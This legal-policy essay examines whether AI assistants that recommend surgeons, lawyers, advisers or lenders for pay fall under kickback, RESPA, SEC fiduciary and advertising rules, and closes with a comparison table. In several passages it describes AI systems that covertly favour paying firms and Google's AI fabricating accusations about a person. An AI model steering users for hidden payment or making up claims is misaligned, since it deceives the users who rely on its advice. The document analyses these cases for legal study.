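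Some states have loosened their rules. Utah began letting approved companies share fees with lawyers in 2020, under supervision, and Arizona abolished Rule 5.4 in 2021. Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues at Stanford studied both states in *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022) and found few consumer complaints. This is some evidence against the fear that outside money corrupts legal work. It is weaker evidence about paid recommendations, because a client sent to a good lawyer instead of a better one seldom finds out and so doesn't complain.

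Most states have kept the compromise. In June 2026, New York adopted most of the ABA's more relaxed advertising rules but left its rule on payment for referrals unchanged (Gross 2026, *Amendments Adopted To Advertising Rules*).

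## The case for a duty of loyalty: financial advisers and AI fiduciaries

The rules for doctors and lawyers restrict paying to obtain clients, but they do not require anyone to recommend well. A fiduciary duty would, because it is a legal duty to act in another person's interest. It consists of a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. Some scholars want AI operators to owe this duty to their users, because people who ask an assistant for advice trust it much as they would a human adviser.

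US investment advisers are a good example of how the duty of loyalty works with referrals, because they are fiduciaries and many pay other people to find them clients.

### What loyalty and care add to a label

Loyalty means a fiduciary may not put her own interest, or a third party's, ahead of the client's. Trust law has the strictest version. If a trustee sells the trust's house to herself, the beneficiary can cancel the sale even if the price was fair and the trustee meant well. Courts call this the "no further inquiry" rule because they do not ask whether the deal did any harm. The trustee is protected only if the beneficiary agreed to the sale knowing all the facts, or if the trust document or a court allowed it.

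The duty of care requires an adviser to work with the skill and diligence of a competent person in the same job. She has to find out what the client needs, look into the options and have a reasonable basis for what she recommends. She can meet this duty even if the investment performs badly, because courts judge her conduct at the time.

Suppose the Ohio driver receives a $200,000 settlement and asks her assistant for a financial adviser. In arrangement (D), the operator owns part of a brokerage. A labelling rule would let the assistant recommend that brokerage as long as it mentioned the stake, but a duty of loyalty would forbid it from passing over a cheaper and better firm because of that stake. The duty also covers advice that recommends no particular firm. If the driver would do best to pay off her medical bills first, an assistant that talked her into hiring an adviser because advisory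 firms buy ads would be disloyal, even if its answer contained no sponsored name to label.

The duty of care applies even in arrangement (E), where the operator gains nothing. An assistant would breach it by naming an adviser from memory without checking for a licence or a record of misconduct.

Qiu and Mei offer a way to state disloyalty more exactly. They define commercial influence as the change that an intervention makes to the probability of a recommendation:

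P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the firm, u the user's preferences and c the conversation. The intervention π might be a line in the system prompt that favours the firm, and ∅ means no intervention. If the assistant would name the brokerage in 20% of conversations like the driver's without that line and in 35% with it, the influence is 15 percentage points. A loyal operator would keep this figure at zero. But the formula measures change from what the model does without the intervention. If the model already names a famous and expensive brokerage 60% of the time, a score of zero shows only that the operator has not made things worse, and the duty of care would require the operator to address the 60%.

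### Why honest advice is no defence

The leading American case on advisers' loyalty is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). Capital Gains sold a monthly investment newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers for $18 a year. Six times between March and November 1960, it bought shares in a company, recommended them to its subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold its own shares at a profit when the price rose a few days later. It did not tell subscribers it was doing this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities industry, asked for an injunction requiring the company to disclose the practice.

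The lower courts ruled against the SEC because it had not shown that Capital Gains meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The appeals court also noted that nobody had proved the advice unsound. The Supreme Court reversed, with one justice dissenting. It held that Congress had recognised advisers as fiduciaries in the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and had wanted to "eliminate, or at least to expose" their conflicts of interest. The SEC therefore did not need to prove intent to harm or a loss.

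The Court drew on *Ridgely v. Keene*, a 1909 New York case that closely resembles arrangement (C), the paid mention inside the answer. The publisher of an investment newsletter had secretly taken money to promote a stock. He said he honestly believed his subscribers would profit from it, but the New York court called his belief "wholly immaterial".

This reasoning suits AI systems rather well. The Anti-Kickback Statute requires proof of intent, but *Capital Gains* requires only that the adviser had an undisclosed interest that might have affected the advice. The Court also took seriously a worry advisers themselves had raised in the 1930s, that money sways people without their noticing. Similarly, an operator that trained its model partly on advertising revenue could make it favour profitable answers without any employee intending this.

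The Court, however, only required Capital Gains to disclose its trading and did not decide whether an adviser must stop such trading. Under the profession's stricter code, which the opinion quotes, an adviser's pay should "consist exclusively of direct charges to clients". An operator that followed that code could charge for subscriptions but could not run ads beside its advice.

The SEC restated the duty in a 2019 interpretation of the Act. An adviser must eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent. The client cannot waive the duty as a whole. The adviser must have a reasonable understanding of the client's goals and, if the client is a retail investor, keep that understanding up to date.

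It is unclear whether the operator of an AI assistant could itself be an investment adviser. The Act covers people who advise others about securities for compensation, and SEC staff wrote in 1987 that this can include someone who helps a client choose an investment manager. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court exempted publishers of genuine newsletters that give everyone the same advice. An assistant that picks an adviser to suit the driver's settlement, age and debts does not look much like such a publisher.

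### Advisers may still pay for clients

A financial adviser owes her clients a duty of loyalty that the person who referred them may not share. This helps to explain why the profession with the clearest fiduciary duty has the most relaxed rule on paying for recommendations. The SEC adopted that rule, the Marketing Rule (206(4)-1), in December 2020. It replaced separate rules on advertising and on paid solicitors (SEC, *Investment Adviser Marketing*, 2021). According to the Investment Adviser Association (2023), a trade body, the rule's definition of an advertisement covers both what advisers write about their own services and the endorsements and testimonials they pay for.

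A paid endorsement of an adviser is illegal unless it meets several conditions. The endorser must disclose, clearly and prominently, that the adviser is paying, whether the endorser is a client, and what conflicts of interest result. The audience must also learn the main terms of the payment. If the endorser receives more than $1,000 in twelve months, the adviser needs a written agreement with them and may not knowingly pay them if they have certain disciplinary or criminal findings on their record. The adviser must also have a reasonable basis for believing that the endorsement complies with the rule.

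An advisory firm could pay an operator to have its assistant recommend the firm to someone with a settlement to invest. A surgeon who made the same arrangement to get Medicare patients would probably be committing a felony, and a lawyer who made it would break Rule 7.2.

The conditions would still be hard to meet if a model wrote a new endorsement each time. Under this rule, the SEC could punish the firm for a missing disclosure or an unsupported claim, but not the operator. The rule also covers only advisers who are registered with the SEC or required to register, and these generally manage at least $100 million. State law governs most smaller firms.

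In a risk alert of 16 December 2025, SEC examiners reported that even human promoters often omitted disclosures, including in endorsements by lead generators and adviser referral networks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *SEC Division of Examinations Shares Further Observations on Marketing Rule Compliance*. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Risk Alert on Use of Endorsements and Third Party Ratings* notes that the alert also covered third-party ratings, another form an assistant's answer could take. A risk alert describes problems at the firms examiners happened to visit, so it does not give a reliable rate for the industry.

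The SEC's staff then relaxed one of the conditions. The rule had barred advisers from paying promoters who were subject to certain final orders from a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with disciplinary powers, as Mondaq's *New SEC Staff Guidance Eases Restrictive Model Fee and Promoter Requirements* explains. Since 15 January 2026, advisers may pay some of these promoters if further conditions are met, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Provides Additional Marketing Rule Flexibility With New FAQs*. The requirement to disclose payment has not changed.

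### Brokers and the best-interest rule

Brokers, who sell investments and often earn commissions on them, work under a standard between a salesperson's and a fiduciary's. Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend securities, an investment strategy or a type of account. They may not put their own interest ahead of the customer's. The regulation includes a duty of care taken from fiduciary law, and the SEC has said that brokers cannot comply through disclosure alone.

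The regulation requires a firm to disclose, at a minimum, all its conflicts of interest. If a conflict gives an individual broker a reason to favour himself, the firm must also reduce that incentive. It must eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward selling particular securities within a limited time, because the SEC thought they created too much pressure for lesser measures to work.

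Regulation Best Interest would seldom cover the driver's request, since naming an adviser is not usually recommending a security. But under a rule that copied its steps, an operator might disclose that it sells ads, separate its advertising staff from the people who train the model, and stop rewarding the model for answers that lead to paid bookings.

Several states and a group of financial planners thought the regulation too weak and argued in court that Congress had required the SEC to hold brokers to the same fiduciary duty as advisers. In *XY Planning Network v. SEC* (2020), the Second Circuit held that Congress had allowed this but not required it.

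The choice of standard seems to affect how well customers do. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), the economists Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of deferred annuities, a retirement product, by brokers in states that did and did not impose a fiduciary duty on them. The duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. This is decent evidence that a duty of loyalty improves advice from people paid by commission. But the study covers annuities, whose costs and returns economists can calculate much better than those of choosing a surgeon or a lawyer.

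The SEC also proposed a loyalty rule for firms' use of algorithms in July 2023. Brokers and advisers who use predictive technology to deal with investors would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that puts the firm's interest first, not just disclose it. Industry groups objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

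### Mortgage referrals and steering by comparison sites

If the driver puts her settlement towards a house, she may ask the assistant to recommend a mortgage lender. Section 8 of the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 (RESPA) would then apply. It forbids anyone to give or accept a fee, kickback or "thing of value" under an agreement to refer business connected with most home loans, such as the loan itself, the title insurance or the appraisal. Unlike the Anti-Kickback Statute, it applies even when no public programme pays the bill.

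Congress passed the law because home buyers usually accept whichever provider their estate agent or lender recommends. Providers therefore compete for referrals instead of for buyers, which regulators call reverse competition. In 1982 a House committee warned that people with a financial interest in a company may stop being impartial about it. A year later Congress allowed referrals between businesses with common owners, on conditions that include telling buyers about the shared ownership and leaving them free to choose another provider.

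In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces RESPA, issued an advisory opinion applying section 8 to mortgage comparison websites. Under *Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X); Digital Mortgage Comparison-Shopping Platforms*, a site's operator receives an illegal referral fee when all of the following are true:

1. The site uses or presents information about a participating provider in a way that is not neutral.
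2. This steers the consumer to that provider, or otherwise influences her choice in its favour.
3. The operator receives something of value at least partly for doing so.

A site is neutral if it ranks lenders by a factor that matters to the borrower, such as the annual percentage rate, or by factors the borrower chooses. It can charge lenders for being listed, but charging one lender more than others can be evidence of an illegal fee.

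The full text of the opinion gives many examples of steering, some of them subtle. A site might print every lender's phone number but give web links only for those that pay more. It might show a returning visitor only the lender that ranked first last time. NRMLA, the trade association for reverse mortgage lenders, lists others. A site may not call the highest payer the "best match" or rank its own affiliates above other lenders. It also may not send a consumer straight to whichever lender is available if another would meet her needs better.

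Under the opinion, an operator also cannot excuse steering by saying that a complex algorithm produced it, because the CFPB expects operators to know whether their platforms are neutral. Nor does disclosure make an illegal fee legal. A site breaks the law if it labels a lender "sponsored" but ranks it as though it had earned the position. The opinion distinguishes a referral, which is directed to a person, from marketing aimed at a wide audience, and it treats a site's response to a consumer's search as directed to that consumer. An assistant's reply to the driver also seems to be directed to a person, so a lender could not pay for a better place in it, however prominent the label.

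Loyalty requires more than neutrality. A comparison site can be neutral among the ten lenders that pay to be listed, yet never mention an eleventh with a lower rate. A loyal recommender would have to tell the borrower about that lender, or at least say that it had considered only those ten.

In *CFPB Advisory Opinion Details RESPA Implications* (2023), the law firm Goodwin criticised the opinion from the other direction. It found the idea of a neutral presentation unclear and noted that an operator could disclose everything and still be in breach.

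The opinion still appears to be in force, though few people may be enforcing it. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once (calculated from the totals in the CFPB's *Guidance*). The 2023 opinion is not on the list in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Clark confirmed that September, in *CFPB's 2023 RESPA Guidance Remains in Effect* (2025), that it had survived, and the CFPB's page for the opinion carried no notice of withdrawal in July 2026. The CFPB did withdraw a 2024 circular about digital intermediaries that steer people towards certain financial products, which applied beyond mortgages and would have come closer to covering an AI assistant.

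In the same notice, the CFPB announced that it was cutting back its enforcement. It had already dropped a lawsuit accusing Rocket Homes of requiring estate agents who received its referrals to steer those clients to its sister company, Rocket Mortgage, according to *Rocket Homes off the hook as Trump's CFPB drops lawsuits* (Inman, 2025). In June 2026, Representative Ben Cline asked the FTC to look into similar allegations about property websites and their "contact agent" buttons, according to *FTC asked to review agent referral tools on real estate portals* (Han, 2026).

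Consumers who sue over a breach of a duty of loyalty would face a problem already seen in RESPA cases: they may lack standing, the right to bring the case. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed RESPA claims against the property website Zillow for lack of standing because the plaintiffs had not paid the alleged referral fees (Han, 2026, *Zillow wins dismissal of RESPA claims in Flex referrals case*). Another court held in 2020 that losing the benefit of impartial competition is not enough for standing if the buyer paid no more as a result. The typical victim of a disloyal recommendation is in that position, because they paid a decent professional a normal price. A government agency does not face the same obstacle, which is a reason to have an agency enforce the duty.

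### From human advisers to AI systems

None of these laws makes the operator of a general AI assistant a fiduciary. The best-known argument for making operators fiduciaries began with privacy. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued roughly as follows.

1. The law makes doctors and lawyers fiduciaries because their clients depend on them, know much less than they do and cannot easily check their work.
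2. Clients also have to reveal sensitive information, which a dishonest professional could use against them.
3. Online companies are in a similar position. They know a great deal about their users, who know little about them, and they encourage users to trust them.
4. Online companies should therefore owe their users fiduciary duties, though narrower ones than a doctor owes.

The duties are narrower because people expect less of a website than of a doctor. In Balkin's view, a company betrays its users if it wins their trust and then uses what it has learned against them, but not merely by making money from their data. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), he extended the argument to companies that run robots, algorithms and AI agents.

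The first three premises fit AI assistants better than they fit the social networks Balkin had in mind. The driver tells her assistant about her injury, her debts and her settlement. She asks it to recommend a surgeon because she cannot judge surgeons herself, and OpenAI's promise of unbiased answers encourages her to rely on its answers.

But the fourth premise leaves a gap, because Balkin's duties mainly concern what a company does with personal information, and an assistant can give a disloyal recommendation without using any. Someone who types only "financial adviser in Columbus", for example, has revealed almost nothing. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog partly closed this gap in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to design tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them.

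*AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey and colleagues, addresses AI more directly. It observes that people assume a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser is acting for them, and are likely to assume the same of an AI system even when its designers have built in a conflict of interest. It proposes calling a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts, makes the remaining ones visible and puts users first. Users could then compare assistants by how loyal they are, and companies might compete on loyalty without any new law. The paper also considers stronger measures, including regulation. Competition would work only if customers could tell a loyal assistant from one that merely claims to be, which is difficult when a disloyal assistant simply leaves a name out of its recommendations.

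In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman assume the duty exists and ask how engineers could comply with it. They address organisations that are already fiduciaries, such as an advisory firm that hands part of its work to an AI system. The designer first studies the context the system will operate in, then identifies its principals, the people it must serve, and works out what their best interests are. After that, the designer makes the system loyal to those interests and suitably careful in pursuing them. An auditor can follow the same steps afterwards.

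Applying the procedure to the driver's request raises questions that are easy to miss if we say only that the assistant should be loyal. If she reaches the assistant through her health insurer's app, the insurer, which would like her to see a cheap surgeon, may consider itself the principal. Her best interests may also differ from what she asks for. The assistant has other users too. If it sends everyone in Columbus with a bad knee to the same excellent surgeon, the surgeon's waiting list will grow until the advice no longer helps any of them.

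Under a duty of loyalty, the operator's revenue should not be part of what the system is built to maximise, whether through the system prompt, the training rewards or the choice of directory. A duty of care would include checking each name against a licensing register before the driver sees it. Benthall and Shekman present the approach as a remedy for the weakness of consent, because few users understand a complex system well enough to agree to it meaningfully.

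### Can a company serve its users and its shareholders?

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that directors of an American company already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If an online company makes money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, what is good for shareholders will often be bad for users. Adding a duty to users would then give directors conflicting obligations, unless judges weakened that duty until it no longer threatened the business.

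Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors have no duty to break the law for their shareholders' benefit. If the law required loyalty to users, the company would have to earn its profits within that limit, just as it must within the limits of pollution law. Finance supports his argument, because large listed companies own advisory firms that owe loyalty to their clients, and the companies' directors still answer to shareholders.

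But those firms mostly charge the people they advise, whereas an ad-funded assistant is paid by advertisers. Balkin's answer does not resolve this part of Khan and Pozen's criticism. The duty would fit a subscription service such as Anthropic's fairly easily, while OpenAI's free plan could meet it only if ads do not in fact influence answers. Google's booking arrangement with Zocdoc might not meet it, since the assistant never considers surgeons outside Zocdoc's network.

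OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits with the interests of people affected by the business and a stated public benefit. In principle, this eases the conflict between profit and users' interests, but it doesn't require directors to put users first. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

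Khan and Pozen also found the proposed duties vague, which is a real problem for recommendations. If one knee surgeon has better results but another is nearer and has an appointment next week, reasonable people would disagree about which is better for the driver. But courts applying fiduciary law usually examine whether the adviser found out what the client needed, looked at a fair range of choices and kept her own interest out of the decision. They rarely have to decide which option was best. An operator's logs and ranking code could provide evidence on much of this. Some parts of the duty are also as clear as any advertising rule. For example, an operator that sells higher positions in its answers puts its own interest first, regardless of which surgeon is listed at the top.

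A vague duty with heavy penalties could also make operators too cautious. The safest choice for an operator would be to have its assistant name no one and refer the driver to a state bar association or a hospital switchboard. She would lose the comparison she wanted and might choose whichever firm had the largest advertisement. Regulation Best Interest partly addresses this problem because it applies to each recommendation rather than the whole relationship, and it does not require that the investment do well.

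Khan and Pozen also feared that a fiduciary label would make dominant companies look trustworthy and reduce the pressure for stronger measures, such as antitrust cases. Balkin thought a government could impose fiduciary duties and pursue stronger measures too. Who is right depends more on politics than on law, and the CFPB's recent retreat shows that a duty can remain law while hardly anyone enforces it.

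The hardest objection to a duty of loyalty is that fiduciary law often lets a fiduciary keep a conflict of interest if she discloses it. *Capital Gains* ended in an order to disclose, and the Marketing Rule allows advisers to buy endorsements openly. An operator could mention its commercial partners in the terms of service, count the user's click as consent and keep the same arrangements. The duty would then add only another disclosure, placed where users are likely to miss it. Experiments on whether people act on such disclosures give little reason to rely on them.

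Defenders of the duty can answer that the click would not count as valid consent. The SEC expects disclosure specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to consent to it, and it does not accept a blanket waiver from a retail client. Even valid consent leaves the duty of care in place, so an adviser who has disclosed her commission must still recommend something suitable. Qiu and Mei add a reason why labels alone are not enough. A label can mark a named firm but not easily a slanted comparison or a nudge towards booking, and users cannot discount an influence they do not notice.

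Lawmakers can also prohibit certain conflicts of interest even when the customer consents, as the SEC did with brokers' sales contests and Congress did with most mortgage referral fees. For a duty of loyalty to change what assistants recommend, they would probably have to prohibit payment for rank too.

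## Whether a chatbot that names a professional is making a referral

An advertiser carries a seller's message to the public, a referrer sends one person to one professional, and an adviser uses judgement on someone's behalf. An AI recommendation can resemble all three, and its legality may depend on which one a court thinks it most resembles.

Under Judge Bress's opinion in *USA v. Schena* (2025), whether a payment is a crime can depend on whether it goes to a referrer or a marketer. If a laboratory pays a doctor for referring patients, the payment itself is the inducement. If it pays a marketer to talk to doctors, prosecutors must also prove undue influence, such as lies about the tests. So an addiction clinic that knowingly pays an AI assistant's operator for patients has probably committed a crime if the assistant counts as the referrer, but the payment may be legal if the assistant counts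 as a marketer. The case arose under EKRA, the 2018 kickback law for laboratories and addiction treatment, but the court took much of its reasoning from cases on the Anti-Kickback Statute.

### Referral or directory

An assistant's answer looks like a referral because it responds to one person's stated needs. It gives a few names, often with reasons, and may offer to book the appointment. In *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In* (2023), the law firm Mintz described part of the difference between chatbots and conventional search engines. Search engine users choose which sites to open and can judge each one by its source, while a chatbot merges its sources into a single narrative that people may trust without checking.

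A German court has drawn a similar distinction. Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. Techdirt reports that the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction in 2026 because it considered the overview Google's own content rather than a list of search results. ASIS International (2026) notes that search engines usually have some protection from defamation claims because they send users to pages that other people control. The ruling does not cover referrals, and American courts do not have to follow it. But an operator that writes its own answers would struggle to present them as only an index of other people's pages.

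The operator can reply that an assistant also resembles a directory. Anyone can use it, and the user starts the conversation and may ignore the names. The operator has never examined the Ohio driver's knee and has no say in whether a surgeon operates on it. Judge Hamilton (2025), in *United States v. Mark Sorensen*, distinguished aggressive advertising from payments to people who exploit their existing relationships with patients or doctors. A single question from a stranger creates no such relationship, but an assistant that has spent three months helping the driver with her insurance claim, medication and sleep may have something close to one.

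Federal appeals courts are increasingly split over what counts as a referral when a health care company pays advertisers, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Seventh Circuit clarifies Anti-Kickback Statute*.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the assistant gives the driver a list of ten surgeons in Columbus, sorted by distance, without giving an opinion of them. This is close to a directory, and under the bar's rules for lawyers, a bare list would not count as a recommendation. The OIG would probably consider it one if the surgeons had paid to appear, since it thought Zocdoc recommended doctors simply by listing them. The list also becomes less neutral if the assistant chooses the order, because many users will not read to the end.

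If the assistant instead names one surgeon and explains why he suits her, it is making a recommendation in the ordinary sense. Under the reasoning in *Sorensen*, whether it is also making a referral depends on how much of the decision remains hers. If 95 of every 100 people booked the surgeon it named, that would suggest few of them were choosing independently, but it would not prove it, since people also follow advice because it is good.

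A "book now" button beside the professional's name leaves the decision with the driver but makes one option much easier to choose than the rest. The Anti-Kickback Statute also covers payment for arranging care, so an operator that earned a fee for the booking could face a case even if a court found the answer's wording neutral.

An AI agent most clearly makes a referral when it chooses a professional and books an appointment without being asked. The driver might give an agent access to her email so that it can organise her insurance papers. The agent then finds a hospital letter advising her to see a specialist, picks a surgeon and makes an appointment. The pacemaker salesman whom doctors had never overruled would phone the monitoring company and arrange the patient's follow-up himself. Bress cited his case as an example of an intermediary taking over the referring doctor's role, and an agent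 that books without asking does much the same.

An operator might answer that the agent belongs to the user, so the user made the booking. The Ninth Circuit accepted an argument of this kind in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerned a browser assistant that shopped in people's password-protected Amazon accounts at their direction. In March, a district court had ordered Perplexity to stop because Amazon had not authorised the access (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August, holding that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). According to ZwillGen, Amazon had argued that the assistant's acts were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for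 navigating the site. The judges replied that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF.

This reasoning would probably not protect a paid referrer, mainly because the surgeon paid the operator, not the driver. The court was also interpreting a 1986 computer-crime law, and it acknowledged that there was almost no case law on responsibility for AI agents. Its reasoning applies most easily when the user has told the agent what to do, and the driver never asked for an appointment.

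### Who made the recommendation

Several companies may contribute to one answer. Suppose the driver uses a health app. A developer trained the model, the app's operator licensed it and wrote the system prompt, and a partner company chose which surgeons to list in the directory that supplies the names. Under anti-kickback law, the obvious starting point is who was paid for what. A developer that charges the operator for computing time, whichever surgeon comes up, has no stake in the choice. The partner has a stake if surgeons pay it for bookings, and so does the operator if the partner passes on a share.

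The surgeons could not avoid the law by paying a company that does not itself make the choice. In an earlier Fifth Circuit case, *United States v. Shoemaker*, a nurse-staffing business bribed the chairman of a hospital's board, who then rewarded the hospital's chief operating officer for helping. The defendants argued that the law covered only payments to someone with formal authority over the decision. As Bress recounts, the court rejected this argument because anyone wanting to bribe a hospital could then pay a manager one level above the decision-maker. By the same logic, it should not matter that a hospital pays an app's operator while a model picks the surgeon.

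### Whose intent counts

Intent is harder to identify when no employee chose the name. At the June 2026 hearing in the Perplexity case, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia. The court did not need to answer the question. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that judges will instead consider whether a company was reckless in designing, training or deploying its model, or failed to correct it after a warning.

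A Delaware court has begun to consider the effect of such warnings. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Google over false statements generated by its AI tools, including made-up sexual assault accusations and a made-up criminal record. As a public figure, he has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, wrote that this state of mind must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. Starbuck had written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements he sued over came later. The judge thought it possible that the people who police the AI's output had received the letters and done nothing, so she let the case proceed.

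In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), a federal judge in California considered a similar excuse. Investors had lost money after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook, and Meta replied that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. The judge wrote that Meta "does not now get to claim it had no idea", because it had chosen to use the software. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026), which reports the ruling, criticises the judge for giving too little attention to the question of when a machine "knows" something.

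These rulings suggest how a company that makes recommendations could acquire intent over time. In one scenario, a hospital pays an operator for what both regard as a software partnership. The model, trained partly on completed bookings, starts to favour that hospital, though nobody planned it. A rival then sends the operator figures showing the bias. If the managers keep taking the money and don't change the model, a prosecutor could argue that they now know what the hospital is getting for it. The argument isn't conclusive, because the managers could know about the effect without taking money to produce it. Both rulings also came at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

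Starbuck also relied on a statement by Google's AI that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams declined to disregard the statement before the parties had exchanged evidence. A surgeon whom an assistant never names could similarly quote the assistant's statement that it favours hospitals that pay. The quote might help start a lawsuit in Delaware, where the standard for a complaint is low, but it would prove little at trial, because models' explanations of their own behaviour are often made up.

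Anti-kickback law depends much more on intent than advertising rules or a duty of loyalty do, so companies would weaken it most by handing decisions to machines. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal (2026). If such a firm sold referrals, prosecutors might find no responsible person whose intent they could examine.

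### Section 230

An American operator might claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a patient posts a false review of a surgeon, the surgeon can generally sue the patient but not the website.

Section 230 immunity probably does not cover sentences that a model writes itself. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, holds this view, according to Reason, and so do the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer. An operator could argue that the model only rearranges its users' prompts and other people's web pages, so the information still comes from someone else. That argument is more plausible when the assistant quotes a directory word for word than when it writes that Dr. Lee is "ideal for an active person like you".

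The judge in *Bouck* drew a similar line in two rulings on the same day. He refused to apply Section 230 immunity in *Bouck*, where investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text and made images for the ads. He applied it to dismiss *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread ads that the fraudsters wrote. On this reasoning, a card that a hospital writes and an operator only displays would have more protection than praise that the model generates. The judge later dismissed *Bouck* too, in June, because treating Meta as an author of the ads turned the case into a securities claim that the investors could not bring under state law.

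AI companies seem doubtful about the defence. Google did not raise it in its motion against Starbuck, and neither did Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* offers a tactical reason: a company that can win on other grounds has little to gain by inviting a bad precedent. Losing the argument also has worse consequences now, because the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial court denies it the immunity (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*).

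Section 230 immunity does not apply to federal criminal law, so even a broad reading of it would leave the Anti-Kickback Statute intact. The immunity matters more for civil claims, such as a lawsuit by a patient whom an AI assistant sent to a bad surgeon.

### Free speech

Operators can also argue that the First Amendment protects what their models write. Character.AI tried this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over the teenager's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights, the Free Speech Center reports. Those rights could matter for referrals, since people who ask for a surgeon's name have an interest in hearing the answer.

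The teenager's mother argued that words are speech only if a human intends to express something by them. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts that her lawyers cited an old case in which an appeals court doubted that Blackie, a talking cat, had free-speech rights. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, replied that Conway's decision breaks with a tradition of protecting new media. A lawyer on FIRE's side warned in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that without protection, a government could dictate what chatbots say about marriage or gender.

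The two defences conflict, because an operator using Section 230 has to say that the words came from someone else, while the free-speech defence is strongest if the words are the operator's own. An operator could also lose both defences. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that the feeds of social media companies mostly reflect users' tastes and are not the companies' own expression. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that a feature which mixes other people's content with newly generated text might have neither protection.

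The free-speech defence looks fairly weak for paid recommendations. A court that accepted AI output as speech would probably treat a paid mention as advertising, which states may regulate under *Central Hudson*. A kickback ban also restricts the payments an operator may accept rather than what the assistant may write. The defence would be much stronger against a law that specified which surgeons operators must name in unpaid recommendations.

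Recent legislation hardly addresses whether naming a professional counts as a referral. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* (2026) reports that California, Illinois, Nevada and Utah restrict or prohibit mental health services by anyone without a licence, and that a federal bill would address chatbots that appear to provide any professional service. These measures deal with chatbots that act like a therapist or a lawyer, so an assistant that only directs a user to a lawyer would probably fall outside them, even if it is paid to do so.

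### How current rules treat the five arrangements

The table applies current American law to the driver's requests. The anti-kickback entries assume that Medicare covers the patient. Most entries are predictions because no court has ruled on a paid recommendation by an AI assistant.

| Arrangement | Advertising rules | Anti-kickback law (surgeon) | Lawyers' rules (injury lawyer) | Adviser and loyalty rules (financial adviser) |
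|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: labelled ad below the answer | Legal if true and clearly labelled | Probably legal as advertising | Legal if it does not suggest that someone matched the firm to the user's case | Legal if it meets the SEC's advertising standards |
| B: fee per booking, only payers listed | Legal, probably with disclosure of the fee | Illegal if the parties mean it to induce referrals, though the OIG has tolerated versions with safeguards | Often legal as a flat fee per enquiry without praise; generally illegal as a fee per client won | Legal with disclosure |
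| C: paid mention inside the answer | Legal only with a clear label | Probably illegal, even with a label | Illegal if the text vouches for the lawyer, even with a label | Legal with the SEC's disclosures |
| D: operator's own or partner firm | Legal, probably with disclosure of the connection | Depends on the corporate structure; may escape | Most states forbid the operator to own the firm | Legal, probably with disclosure of the connection |
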